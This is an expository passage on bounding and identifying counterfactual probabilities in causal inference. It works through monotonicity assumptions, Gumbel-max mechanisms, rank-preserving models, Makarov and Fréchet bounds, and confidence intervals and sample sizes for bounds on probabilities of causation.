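In the party example, Bob comes to 90 per cent of parties when Ann comes and to 10 per cent when she does not. Both are absent tonight. The probability that he would have come if she had lies between 8/9 and 1, and it depends on t, the share of nights on which he would stay away whatever Ann did. Three assumptions each give t a definite value:

| Assumption | t | Answer | Data that would refute it |
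|---|---|---|---|
| Bob is never spiteful (monotonicity) | 0.10 | 8/9 | He comes less often with Ann than without her |
| His two responses are independent | 0.09 | 0.9 | None |
| He misses Ann's parties only out of spite | 0 | 1 | He misses a larger share of Ann's parties than he attends of the others |

Under independence, Bob's absence tonight gives no information about whether he would come if Ann did, so the probability that he would is his usual attendance rate when she comes. More generally, under independence and no confounding, the probability of sufficiency (PS) equals P(Y₁ = 1) and the probability of necessity (PN) equals P(Y₀ = 0).

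In *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern assume independence in general. They consider this appropriate when the analyst can observe everything that influences the outcome, including the background variables, so that only chance remains. Ordinary records are then enough to estimate PN and PS. They accept that the assumption can fail when an unobserved factor, such as an illness that keeps Bob in bed, affects the outcome in both situations.

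The party data are only just consistent with the spite assumption. Bob misses 10 per cent of the parties that Ann attends. If spite were his only reason, he would have to attend at least 10 per cent of the parties she misses, and he attends exactly 10 per cent of them.

Independence and monotonicity give almost the same probability here, 0.9 and 8/9. But if Bob came half the time whatever Ann did, monotonicity would give 0, independence 0.5 and spite 1.

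### Allowing some exceptions

Monotonicity fails if Bob is spiteful on even one night. In 2023, Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl proposed a weaker version, in which the cause may prevent the outcome in at most a stated share of units. If Bob is spiteful on at most 2 per cent of nights, then t is at least 0.08, and the answer lies between 8/9 and 0.911.

Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables*, extend this idea to treatments with several levels and outcomes with an order, such as low, medium and high. For any two treatments s and t, the analyst may state how far the outcome could move and for what share of people:

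L ≤ P(a ≤ Y_s − Y_t ≤ b) ≤ U.

Ordinary monotonicity sets a = 0, places no upper limit on the change and requires the condition to hold for everyone. Each such assumption limits a sum of response-type probabilities, so the bounds still come from a linear program and are sharp. If the program has no solution, the assumption conflicts with the data.

Hashimoto and colleagues' main example is a Tennessee experiment that randomly assigned pupils to a regular class, a regular class with a teacher's aide or a small class. It includes 5,967 pupils. They divide the third-grade scores into quarters and ask how many pupils would be in the bottom quarter in either kind of regular class but higher in a small one.

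| Assumption | Share of pupils |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 26.1% |
| Adding an aide never lowers a pupil's quarter | 6.4 to 26.1% |
| A small class never lowers it, compared with a class with an aide | 0 to 6.4% |
| Each of these two statements holds for at least 95% of pupils | 1.4 to 11.4% |
| Each step up never lowers the quarter, and no change in class type raises it by more than one | 6.4% |

The figure of 6.4 per cent is the share of pupils in the bottom quarter in classes with an aide minus the share in small classes. If small classes never do harm, exactly 6.4 per cent of pupils would be in the bottom quarter with an aide but higher in a small class. If aides never do harm either, all of these pupils would also be in the bottom quarter without an aide. The two statements together therefore determine the answer, and the one-quarter limit does not narrow it further. Allowing 5 per cent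 of pupils to be exceptions to each statement moves the ends of the interval by 5 points.

The assumption that aides held no pupil back is doubtful. Average scores were 1,228.4 with an aide and 1,228.7 without one. If aides had helped some pupils and held nobody back, they would have raised the average, so either aides made almost no difference to anyone or the assumption is false.

Monotonicity also cannot replace random assignment. In a second example, Hashimoto and colleagues estimate the probability that a student who studied for more than ten hours a week and got a high score would have missed it with less study. If there is no confounding among the 219 students, the strongest monotonicity assumption gives an estimate of 57.5 per cent, with a confidence interval from 19 to 74. If confounding is possible, the interval is 0 to 100 per cent under every one of their monotonicity assumptions.

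### Outcomes without an order

Monotonicity makes sense only if the outcomes have an order. A hospital patient's condition tomorrow may be any of hundreds of combinations of vital signs, many of which are neither better nor worse than each other. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, looked for an assumption that would play the same role for such outcomes. They illustrate the difficulty with four categories and two treatments:

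| Category | Probability with treatment A | Probability with treatment B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

A patient received treatment A and ended up in category 2, and we want to know which category she would have been in with treatment B. A simple model divides the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per category, draws a random number and picks the segment that contains it. If the segments are in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, her number lies between 0.25 and 0.5, an interval that belongs to category 3 under B. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, the same interval belongs to category 4 under B. Both models reproduce every probability in the table, so no data can distinguish them. But category 3 is a strange answer, because B makes it less likely and leaves category 2 as likely as before.

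Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a condition called counterfactual stability. Under this condition, a patient observed in category i could have been in a different category j only if the change of treatment multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. In the example, the patient would have stayed in category 2 or moved to category 4.

With two categories, stability reduces to monotonicity. Ann's presence multiplies the probability that Bob comes by 9 and the probability that he stays away by 1/9. Under stability, if Bob would come without Ann, he would also come with her, which rules out spite and gives 8/9. However, the data determine the direction of this monotonicity. If Bob came less often with Ann, stability would imply that she never attracts him. A trial can refute a monotonicity assumption whose direction the analyst fixed in advance,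 but it cannot refute this one, because the direction always follows the average effect.

Oberst and Sontag use the Gumbel-max model to get a number. Each category's score is the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and the category with the highest score is the outcome. The random number is −log(−log u), where u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Statisticians had long used this method to draw from any set of probabilities. For a counterfactual, the computer draws random numbers that would have produced the observed outcome, replaces the probabilities with the counterfactual ones, and uses the same random numbers to find which category now has the highest score. In the example, the patient stays in category 2 with probability 0.77 and moves to category 4 with probability 0.23.

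For patients from category 2, stability excludes category 3 but allows any split between 2 and 4, so the 77 per cent comes entirely from the choice of Gumbel noise. A mechanism that moves as few patients as possible would leave all the category 2 patients where they were. Another would move them all to category 4 and refill category 2 with patients from category 1. Both satisfy the stability condition and reproduce the table.

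Oberst and Sontag left open whether any model other than Gumbel-max satisfied stability and could reproduce any set of probabilities. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) reports that later researchers found some. That paper, which concerns the text a language model would have produced if the model had been changed, also proves that the Gumbel-max model is unique under the further assumption that the mechanism adds random noise to a fixed score for each option and picks the option with the highest total. Data on the outcomes cannot test that assumption either.

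In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (2021), Lorberbom and colleagues accept that data do not determine the mechanism and propose choosing it by a numerical criterion. They define a family of mechanisms that includes Gumbel-max and train a member of it to estimate counterfactual treatment effects with low variance. The estimates vary less than those from fixed mechanisms, but this is not evidence that the chosen mechanism is the true one. Other papers, such as *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021), use only Gumbel-max models to avoid the problem of non-identifiability.

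Whether this is acceptable depends on the use. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis and trained a program to recommend treatments from their records, which omitted glucose levels and diabetes. Standard evaluations rated the program's policy above the one that had treated the patients, although the program's policy was much worse. The average over counterfactual histories was just as misleading, but the individual histories were useful for choosing cases to review. In about 10 per cent of cases, the model predicted that a patient who had died would probably have lived under the new policy. Oberst and Sontag examined one such patient and found that the policy would have stopped treatment while her glucose was dangerously low. If the Gumbel assumption leads a doctor to review the wrong patients, the doctor reads some charts unnecessarily, but a court that relied on the same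 numbers could decide a case wrongly.

### Continuous outcomes and ranks

Many outcomes, such as blood pressure or income, vary continuously. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs* (Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman, 2023) uses two simple models to show how wrong counterfactual estimates can be for such outcomes. In both models, a coin toss decides the treatment X, and a background variable U is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

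| | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Y = U − 1 | Y = U |
| Model 2 | Y = −U | Y = U |

In both models, untreated outcomes are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and treated outcomes between 0 and 1, so the two fit any data equally well. For an untreated person with Y = −0.2, Model 1 implies that U = 0.8, so her outcome with treatment would have been 0.8. Model 2 implies that U = 0.2, so her outcome would have been 0.2.

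Model 1 preserves ranks, while Model 2 reverses them. Model 1 pairs an untreated outcome of −0.2, which is higher than 80 per cent of untreated outcomes, with a treated outcome of 0.8, which is higher than 80 per cent of treated ones. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that the answer is unique if the outcome is a single number with a smooth, strictly increasing cumulative distribution and is, under every treatment, a smooth, strictly increasing function of one background variable, U. Under these conditions, a person's rank in U is also her rank in the outcome, whatever the treatment. An untreated person with outcome y would therefore have had the treated outcome with the same rank, F₁⁻¹(F₀(y)), where F₀ and F₁ are the shares of people at or below a given outcome without and with treatment. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman credit an earlier proof of uniqueness to Lu and colleagues (2020).

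The theorem does not require a particular formula, and it covers models in which the background variable is added to some function of the treatment. In such a model of the tutoring trial, where scores average 100 without tutoring and 110 with it, a pupil who scored 85 without tutoring would have scored 95 with it. A trial with a continuous outcome cannot refute the assumption of a strictly increasing function, because a model that preserves ranks can reproduce any two continuous distributions. Only an outcome with repeated values, such as many exact zeros, would be incompatible with the assumption.

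The restriction to one background variable is severe. Diet and genes may both affect a patient's blood pressure, and a drug may change how much each matters. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that no comparable guarantee holds for general mechanisms with several background variables. Suppose two background variables are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A scatter plot of them is a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. Rotating the variables only for treated people therefore leaves the data unchanged but changes which treated outcome is paired with which untreated one.

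For example, let the outcome without treatment be U₁ and the outcome with treatment be U₁ cos θ − U₂ sin θ, where θ can be any angle. Both outcomes have the same normal distribution at every angle, and the correlation between them is cos θ. An angle of 0 preserves ranks, 90 degrees makes the outcomes independent, and 180 degrees reverses the ranks. For an untreated person whose outcome is one standard deviation above average, the expected outcome with treatment could therefore be anywhere from one standard deviation above average to one below.

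One such assumption is that the important unobserved factor has only a few values, such as the stages of a disease. De Brouwer (2022), in *Deep Counterfactual Estimation with Categorical Background Variables*, proves that counterfactuals are then approximately identified if the treatment is continuous, each hidden group's responses change continuously with it, and the groups remain distinguishable by their outcomes. The outcomes at any one dose form clusters. Data from a low and a high dose alone don't show which clusters belong to the same group, but following each cluster through the doses in between does. The method then assigns a patient to the group whose predicted outcome is closest to hers and uses that group's predicted outcome at another dose as her counterfactual.

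With unlimited data, the average error is at most δ, which bounds how far outcomes within a group typically lie from the group's mean. If the remaining noise is additive, the error disappears. The argument would not help with Ann's party, because she either comes or does not, so there are no intermediate values to follow. Overlapping clusters in the data could refute the assumption that the groups are distinguishable, but no data could confirm that a patient would remain in her group at another dose.

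### How wrong could a learned model be?

Researchers have trained neural networks to act as structural equations for images, patient records and other complicated data. A network that fits the data perfectly may still give the wrong counterfactuals, as the two simple models show. Proving identifiability for each new network would be laborious, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a numerical check:

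1. Train a model on the data in the usual way.
2. Train a second model of the same kind to fit the data equally well while disagreeing with the first model's counterfactuals as much as possible.

If the second model cannot give different counterfactuals from the first without fitting worse, the counterfactuals are identified within that class of models. Otherwise, the largest difference between their counterfactuals estimates the first model's worst possible error.

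Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman tested the method on two simulated problems. In the first, the thickness of a handwritten digit affects its brightness through a strictly increasing function of one background variable, so the theorem guarantees a unique answer. As it should, the second model's fit began to worsen as soon as its training encouraged disagreement. The second problem had a two-dimensional outcome and two background variables, and the fit remained good until the mean squared disagreement reached about 1. They had scaled this problem so that changing the treatment produced a mean squared change in the outcome of about 1. In the worst case, then, the trained network would predict no better than assuming that the treatment has no effect.

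Like Zaffalon and colleagues' repeated expectation-maximisation, the check can miss the most extreme model and so understate the possible error. Training was also unstable when the program simply maximised disagreement, so Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman set target levels of disagreement and recorded how well the second model could fit at each level. The result is also only as reliable as the assumed class of models. In the handwriting problem, they gave the network the correct functional form, which no one would know for real data.

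### What two distributions allow

An analyst who does not want to assume any pairing can ask what all possible pairings have in common. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds answer this for the probability that both outcomes are low:

max{0, F₁(y₁) + F₀(y₀) − 1} ≤ P(Y₁ ≤ y₁, Y₀ ≤ y₀) ≤ min{F₁(y₁), F₀(y₀)}.

The upper bound holds because the two outcomes cannot both be low more often than either one is low. The lower bound holds because two groups whose shares of the population add up to more than 100 per cent must overlap. Preserving ranks attains the upper bound, and reversing them attains the lower. For Bob, the probability of staying away in both cases is t, and the formula gives a lower bound of max{0, 0.1 + 0.9 − 1} = 0 and an upper bound of min{0.1, 0.9} = 0.1, which are the limits in the party example.

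People usually care more about the difference between the two outcomes. The Makarov bounds, which the mathematician G. D. Makarov derived in 1981, limit the share of people whose gain is at most d. For continuous outcomes, let m be the smallest value, and M the largest, of F₁(y) − F₀(y − d) over all y. Then

max{0, M} ≤ P(Y₁ − Y₀ ≤ d) ≤ 1 + min{0, m}.

In the tutoring trial, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups, between 0 and 74 per cent of pupils fail to gain from tutoring. The upper bound comes from comparing the groups at a score of 105. Without tutoring, 63 per cent of pupils score below 105, and with tutoring 37 per cent do. At least 26 per cent of pupils must therefore move from below 105 to above it, and all of them gain, so at most 74 per cent fail to gain. No other cut-off gives a lower upper bound.

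| Pairing | Pupils who do not gain |
|---|---|
| Everyone gains 10 points | 0% |
| The two scores are independent | 32% |
| Tutoring reverses the ranks | 37% |
| As many pupils as possible keep the same score | 74% |

In the last case, 74 per cent of pupils have the same score either way and the rest gain 38 points on average. Reversing the ranks gives only half the maximum, so an interval based on just the two extreme pairings would have been much too narrow.

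Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, show that those two pairings bound the average of a large class of functions g(Y₁, Y₀) of a person's two outcomes. The bounds are sharp if g is bounded and the effect of raising one outcome on g always increases with the other outcome, or always decreases with it. The squared difference (Y₁ − Y₀)² meets this condition. In the tutoring trial, the standard deviation of the gain is therefore between 0, when everyone gains the same, and 30, when ranks reverse. Whether a pupil gains at all does not meet the condition, so that question needs Makarov's formula.

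Their results also cover the ratio Y₁/Y₀. As far as they know, nobody had bounded its average before. Suppose that half of the people in each arm of a trial have an outcome of 1 and the other half an outcome of 4. The ratio of the two averages is 1 whether the treatment changes nobody's outcome or switches everybody's between 1 and 4. But the average ratio is 1 in the first case and 2.125 in the second, because half of the people then have a ratio of 4 and the other half a ratio of 1/4.

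Kawakami and Tian recommend comonotonicity if the analyst is willing to assume a pairing. Under this assumption, if one person would do better than another without the treatment, she would do at least as well as the other with it. Comonotonicity allows ties, so it is weaker than requiring a strictly increasing function and also applies to discrete outcomes. They find it plausible when two treatments differ only in dose or intensity. The opposite assumption, countercomonotonicity, may suit a remedial course that helps the weakest pupils most. For a yes-or-no outcome, comonotonicity means that the treatment either harms nobody or helps nobody.

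Kawakami and Tian write that data generally cannot test these assumptions. Comonotonicity is a partial exception when the outcome is binary and the analyst has both a trial and records of people who chose their own treatment. An outcome rate in the records that does not lie between the two trial rates would refute comonotonicity, as in Tian and Pearl's check on monotonicity.

### When the exact outcome is known

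The Makarov bounds describe a population. A patient who wants to know what another treatment would have done for her is asking a more specific question, because she already knows her own outcome. Conditioning on that outcome makes the bounds looser when outcomes are continuous.

In the tutoring trial, if any pairing of scores with and without tutoring is possible, the pupils whose scores without tutoring fall in some narrow band could be the ones who do best with tutoring or the ones who do worst.

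| Share of pupils in the band | Their possible average score with tutoring |
|---|---|
| 10% | 84 to 136 |
| 1% | 70 to 150 |
| 0.1% | 59 to 161 |

As the band shrinks to a single exact score, the interval expands to the full range of possible scores, even if that range has no upper or lower limit. This happens because so few pupils have exactly that score that their results with tutoring could take any value without visibly changing the overall distribution.

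Requiring smooth equations does not prevent this. Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) prove in *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model* that, with two or more background variables and no confounding, the interval covers the whole range of treated outcomes "no matter how smooth the class of functions is".

Their argument is geometric. Two background variables serve as the coordinates of a map, and contour lines connect people who have the same outcome, with one set of lines for untreated outcomes and another for treated ones. Everybody who scored exactly 85 without tutoring lies on one line of the first set. The contours of the second set can bend smoothly until the region of the very highest tutored scores follows that line. The region must keep its area, which determines how many people have such scores. But a line has no area,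 so a region of any size can contain nearly all of it.

Melnychuk and colleagues therefore limit how sharply the contours may bend. Their parameter κ is the largest permitted curvature, which in two dimensions is 1 divided by the radius of the tightest bend. For any finite κ, the interval is strictly narrower than the full range, and it widens as κ grows.

Even when κ = 0, so that every contour is straight, the answer is still an interval, because the two sets of contours may run in different directions. The interval runs from the lowest to the highest of four numbers: the treated outcome with the same rank, the treated outcome with the reversed rank, the average of a lower tail of the treated outcomes, and the average of an upper tail. For a pupil at or below the median, each tail contains twice the share of pupils who score no higher than she does. A score of 85 is at the 16th percentile,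 so each tail contains 32 per cent of pupils. The four numbers are then 95, 125, 93 and 127, which gives an interval from 93 to 127. This includes all three of the earlier answers for this pupil, 95, 110 and 125.

Data cannot refute a limit κ on curvature or suggest a value for it. A model in which only one background variable matters has straight contours and can reproduce any two continuous distributions, so even κ = 0 always fits. Melnychuk and colleagues interpret κ as the degree of non-linearity in how the outcome depends on unobserved factors that interact with the treatment. A doctor who thinks that a rare genetic condition could completely change a patient's response should allow a large κ, but it is hard to see how she would choose between, say, 5 and 10.

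Melnychuk and colleagues train neural networks to fit the data while pushing the counterfactual up or down, with a penalty for curvature that the user sets instead of κ. In tests with 1,000 simulated outcomes per treatment, the bounds came close to the rank-preserving and rank-reversing answers under a heavy penalty, and with a light one they spread towards the full range. But the exact relation between the penalty and κ is unknown, and computing the true bounds for a given κ is infeasible even for normal distributions. For outcomes with several peaks, the contours never bent in some runs, and the bounds came out too narrow.

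### Weighing the models that remain

Bounds give the range of answers across all models that fit the data, without weighting the models. A Bayesian analyst instead assigns each model a probability and reports the resulting distribution of answers. Han, Lin and colleagues (2026) do this in *CAFE* when the causal diagram is unknown as well as the equations. They assume that every variable is observed and that each equation has an additive, independent background variable. The diagram and the data distribution then determine an individual's counterfactual outcome exactly, so with unlimited data the only uncertainty is about the diagram.

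Their test case has a treatment, an outcome and a third variable, all normal with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Any of the six possible causal orders fits these data perfectly. If a person's treatment had been one unit higher, the orders imply the following:

| Causal order | Change in the outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome before treatment (three orders) | 0 | 1/2 |
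| Treatment first (two orders) | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Third variable, then treatment, then outcome | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The bounds on the change are 0 and 1/2. In the Bayesian answer, no change is the most probable case, but that information comes from the prior distribution, which treats all six orders alike. Someone who knew that the treatment came before the outcome would discard the first row. More data would not change the weights. None of the six models predicts a change equal to the distribution's average, about 0.22.

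Computing such distributions exactly is usually impossible, because the number of diagrams grows extremely fast with the number of variables. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated problems with known answers to approximate the distribution for a new data set in one step. With 1,000 records from the test case, its predictions were close to the correct three-part distribution. They also tested it in a simulation of a valve factory where some variables were unobserved and the noise was not additive. It correctly predicted whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for simply assuming that the result would not change.

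Unlike most of the assumptions about pairing, additive noise can be refuted by data. If noise is additive, then in at least one causal order, what remains of each variable after subtracting the influence of its causes is independent of those causes. If no order passes this test, the assumption is false. In the three-variable example, all six orders pass, so the test cannot help to choose among them.

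## Estimating the bounds from samples

The formulas for the bounds require exact probabilities, but an analyst has only sample frequencies. In the cholestyramine trial, the estimated bounds on the average effect are 0.392 and 0.780. The published frequencies imply arms of 172 and 165 patients, which give standard errors of 0.044 for the lower bound and 0.034 for the upper. A trial 100 times as large would reduce both errors to a tenth of their size. The interval would still be about 0.39 wide, because nobody knows how the patients who did not take the drug would have responded to it. Only a stronger assumption or a different kind of data can narrow it further.

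### Covering the answer or the whole interval

A 95 per cent confidence interval contains the true value in 95 per cent of samples. With bounds, the analyst must decide whether the interval should contain the whole range between the true bounds or only the true value, which lies in that range. Imbens and Manski (2004) showed in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters* that the interval can be shorter if it only has to contain the true value.

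If the true bounds are far apart, the true value can be close to at most one of them, so the interval can miss it at only one end. The analyst can therefore allow a 5 per cent chance of error at each end instead of 2.5 per cent, and extend each end by 1.645 standard errors instead of 1.96. For cholestyramine, this gives an interval from 0.32 to 0.84, compared with 0.31 to 0.85 for an interval meant to cover both true bounds.

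The shorter interval contains the true value too rarely when the true bounds are close together, because an error at either end can then leave that value outside the interval. If the bounds coincide, the interval contains the true value in only 90 per cent of samples. A larger sample does not solve the problem in general, because for every sample size there are populations whose bounds are close enough to cause it, as Molinari (2020) explains in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*.

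Imbens and Manski's solution is to let the multiplier depend on the estimated width. Let w be the width divided by the larger of the two standard errors, and let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution. The multiplier c solves

Φ(c + w) − Φ(−c) = 0.95.

The critical value is 1.96 when w = 0, 1.77 when w = 0.5, 1.68 when w = 1, and almost exactly 1.645 once w reaches 2.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that this result depends on a hidden assumption that the estimate of the bounds' width becomes extremely precise as the true width approaches zero. The natural bounds for a trial with non-compliance satisfy this assumption because their width is the sum of two non-compliance rates, and a sample from a population with almost no non-compliance will contain almost none.

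With other bounds, the estimated lower bound can be above the upper one, and some confidence intervals are then empty. Stoye's *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) gives an interval that is never empty. But crossed bounds can also be a useful sign that the assumptions are false, especially when the data come as close to violating their model as the PeptAid figures do.

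Sometimes only one of the two bounds has to be estimated. With observational data alone, for example, the lower bound on the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0 regardless of the observed frequencies. In such cases the analyst only has to add a margin to the upper bound, as *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) explains.

### Why sample bounds come out too narrow

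These methods assume that the estimated endpoints are correct on average. But most bounds in this field are the maximum or minimum of several terms, and computing them from sample frequencies makes the interval too narrow on average.

Suppose the true recovery rate is 50 per cent in both arms of a trial. PNS is at most the smaller of P(Y₁ = 1) and P(Y₀ = 0), which are both 0.5, so the true upper bound is 0.5. With 100 patients per arm, the estimate of each probability has a standard error of 0.05, and the analyst reports the smaller estimate as the bound. The reported bound is too high only if both estimates are too high, which happens in about a quarter of trials. The reported bound averages 0.472, which is below the true bound.

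The estimated lower bound is the larger of 0 and the difference between the two recovery rates. Chance differences in the drug's favour raise it, but differences in the other direction cannot lower it below 0, so it averages 0.028. The true bounds are 0 and 0.5, so a typical trial gives an interval that is too narrow at both ends. If the drug cures half of the patients and prevents the other half from recovering, PNS is exactly 0.5, and the estimated interval excludes it in about three quarters of trials. With larger trials, the interval excludes it about as often, but by a smaller margin.

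Near ties also occur in real data. In the cholestyramine trial, 8.1 per cent of the placebo group improved, and 7.3 per cent of the drug group improved without taking the drug. Because these shares are similar, other terms in Balke and Pearl's formulas come within 0.008 of the natural bounds at both ends. If the published frequencies were the true ones, applying all eight rows of the formulas to new trials of this size would give intervals about 0.02 too narrow on average. In this trial, nobody on placebo could get the drug, so there are no defiers, the natural bounds are sharp, and the analyst can ignore the other rows.

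The general remedy in *Intersection Bounds* (Chernozhukov, Lee and Rosen, 2009) is to correct each term for its imprecision before choosing among them. For an upper bound, the analyst adds to each term a multiple of its standard error, then takes the smallest result. Suppose one term is 0.45 with a standard error of 0.02, and another is 0.40 with a standard error of 0.15. The uncorrected bound is 0.40, from the less reliable term. For two independent terms and 95 per cent confidence, the multiplier is 1.95. The corrected terms are 0.49 and 0.69, so the more precise term determines the bound. The method also drops terms that are clearly too large to matter, which keeps the multiplier from being larger than necessary.

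A smaller multiplier gives a corrected estimate instead of a confidence limit. Exact unbiasedness is impossible in general for such a minimum, so Chernozhukov and colleagues aim for the weaker property of half-median unbiasedness: the estimated upper bound is at or above the true one, and the estimated lower bound at or below the true one, each in at least half of samples. In the trial with 100 patients per arm, adding 0.027 to both upper terms achieves this.

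*Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024), which uses this method for effects that pass through a mediator, points out another fault in the uncorrected approach. The standard error of the chosen term does not account for the possibility that a different term gives the true bound. The ordinary bootstrap, which recomputes the bounds on random resamples of the data, is not generally valid for maxima and minima, so it is not a reliable substitute.

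### Averaging over groups

Measured characteristics can narrow the true bounds themselves. The sample of 700 patients that Mueller and colleagues analysed in 2022 shows how much. Assume that treatment is unconfounded among men and among women. The ceiling on PNS is then the smaller of the recovery rate with treatment and the non-recovery rate without it:

| | Recovered with treatment | Did not recover without it | Ceiling on PNS |
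|---|---|---|---|
| Men (470) | 313 of 354 | 2 of 116 | 0.017 |
| Women (230) | 1 of 110 | 107 of 120 | 0.009 |
| Everyone, adjusted for sex | 60% | 30% | 0.30 |

Averaging the upper bounds for men and women gives 0.015, one twentieth of the upper bound from the overall rates. The overall rates alone are consistent with the people who would recover with treatment being largely the same people who would not recover without it. The separate rates rule this out, because nearly everyone who would recover with treatment is a man and nearly everyone who would not recover without it is a woman.

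Finer groups can never widen the true bounds, but they make the inward bias worse. Take the trial with 100 patients per arm and a 50 per cent recovery rate, and divide the patients into groups at random, so that the groups carry no information. The true bounds remain 0 and 0.5, but the average estimates change:

| Groups | Patients per arm in each group | Average estimated bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.03 and 0.47 |
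| 10 | 10 | 0.09 and 0.41 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.19 and 0.31 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

In the last row, the interval has shrunk to a single point. Each group contains one treated and one untreated patient, and the calculation uses their outcomes as if they came from the same person under both conditions.

Splitting the sample prevents this. The analyst uses one half to decide which term to apply in each group and the other half to estimate that term. Because each term is a valid bound on its own, a bad choice makes the true interval wider than necessary but not wrong. With random groups, the upper estimate averages 0.5 whichever term the first half selects. In a randomised trial, the analyst can choose the terms using a machine-learning model that predicts outcomes from dozens of characteristics. If the model predicts badly, the bounds are less precise but still valid.

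### A bound of 0.015 and a model with 0.15

Zaffalon and colleagues use the same 700 patients and a model with a PNS of 0.15 to argue against bounds derived without known equations. They write that this model is "not at all unlikely" to produce the sample, because the ratio between its log-likelihood and that of the unrestricted model is 0.71.

A ratio of log-likelihoods is a poor guide here because the log-likelihoods are around −1,000, so a modest proportional difference between them corresponds to an enormous difference in probability. The model gives each treated woman a 0.47 chance of recovery, so the probability that at most one of 110 recovers is about 5 × 10⁻²⁹. The whole sample is about 10⁶⁰ times less probable under this model than under the best-fitting one.

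The formula gives an interval that contains the true value, 0.154, when it is applied to the model's own probabilities. Among women, 47 per cent recover with treatment and 47 per cent fail to recover without it, so the upper bound is 0.47. Among men, 9.1 per cent fail to recover either way, so the upper bound is 0.091. The weighted average of these, 0.216, is the overall upper bound, and the lower bound is 0.

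In an appendix, Zaffalon and colleagues accept that the problem disappears with unlimited data, but they are concerned with finite samples, whose frequencies they take as given. They call a model incompatible with a sample if no distribution of its background variables reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. A canonical model automatically leaves out the incompatible models, one of which may be the true one.

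But requiring exact agreement is too strict. In their model, men recover at the same rate with and without treatment, so any sample in which the two rates differ is incompatible with it. That includes almost every sample the model generates. Even an analyst who knew the equations would get no bounds, because the program would have no solution.

Their warning still matters for small samples. In samples of 70 patients from their model, the estimated upper bound would fall below the true PNS about a third of the time, compared with about 1% of the time in samples of 700. The PNS bounds change continuously with the frequencies, so a small error in the frequencies causes only a small error in the bounds. There is therefore no sample size at which the PNS bounds suddenly become trustworthy, although Zaffalon and colleagues suggest there might be one.

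They are also right that the figure of 0.015 needs a margin of error. It depends on two untreated men who did not recover and one treated woman who did. Exact binomial limits for these two counts raise the upper bound to just under 0.06 at 95 per cent confidence, about four times the published figure but still well below 0.15.

### How many people a study needs

Li, Mao and Pearl (2022), in *Probabilities of Causation: Adequate Size of Experimental and Observational Samples*, calculated how many people are enough to estimate the bounds on PNS to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. The most demanding term is the upper bound

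P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1) + P(x, y′) + P(x′, y),

which contains four estimated probabilities. They add the largest possible margins of error for all four, as if every error were at its worst and in the least favourable direction. This gives 6,147 people in the trial and another 6,147 in the observational data.

Cheng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *General sample size analysis for probabilities of causation*, reduce both numbers to 1,921. They add variances instead of margins, because errors in the two arms and in the observational data are independent and partly cancel out. With m people in the trial, divided equally between the arms, and n in the observational data, the margin of error for this term is at most

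1.96 × √(1/m + 1/(4n)).

Even with unlimited observational data, the trial would need 1,537 people.

Li and colleagues underestimate the sample size needed to estimate the simplest terms. They write that 385 people in the trial are enough to estimate P(Y₁ = 1) to within 0.05, but only about half of those people receive the treatment, so the margin could be 0.07.

Both papers test their results on the same two simulated populations, with 1,000 repetitions for each sample size. With 385 or 1,537 people from each source, some of Li and colleagues' estimated lower bounds were higher than the true PNS, but with 6,147 the estimated bounds always contained it. The average error was below 0.05 at about 300 people, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that 500 may be enough in practice. That is too optimistic, because they average signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Even a small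 average absolute error would not show that 95 per cent of estimates fall within 0.05.

The figure of 1,921 also applies to only one term at a time. When two terms tie, the error in their minimum does not follow a normal distribution even in large samples, and Cheng and colleagues compute confidence intervals by simulation. They consider ties rare, which is true of exact ties, but a near tie has much the same effect in a sample of ordinary size, as the cholestyramine figures show.

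The probability of necessity (PN) can take far more data to estimate, because its formula divides by P(x, y), which is only 0.001 in Mr A's case. Estimating the lower bound on his PN to within 0.05 would take about 21 million people in the control group alone.

### Prior beliefs inside the bounds

A Bayesian analysis can give a single distribution for the effect even when the data determine only an interval. *A Clinician's Tool for Analyzing Non-compliance* (Chickering and Pearl, 1996) describes a program that does this for trials in which some patients do not follow their assignment. The investigator enters prior probabilities for the sizes of the different groups of patients. The program combines these with the trial data by Gibbs sampling, which draws each unknown in turn given the current values of the others.

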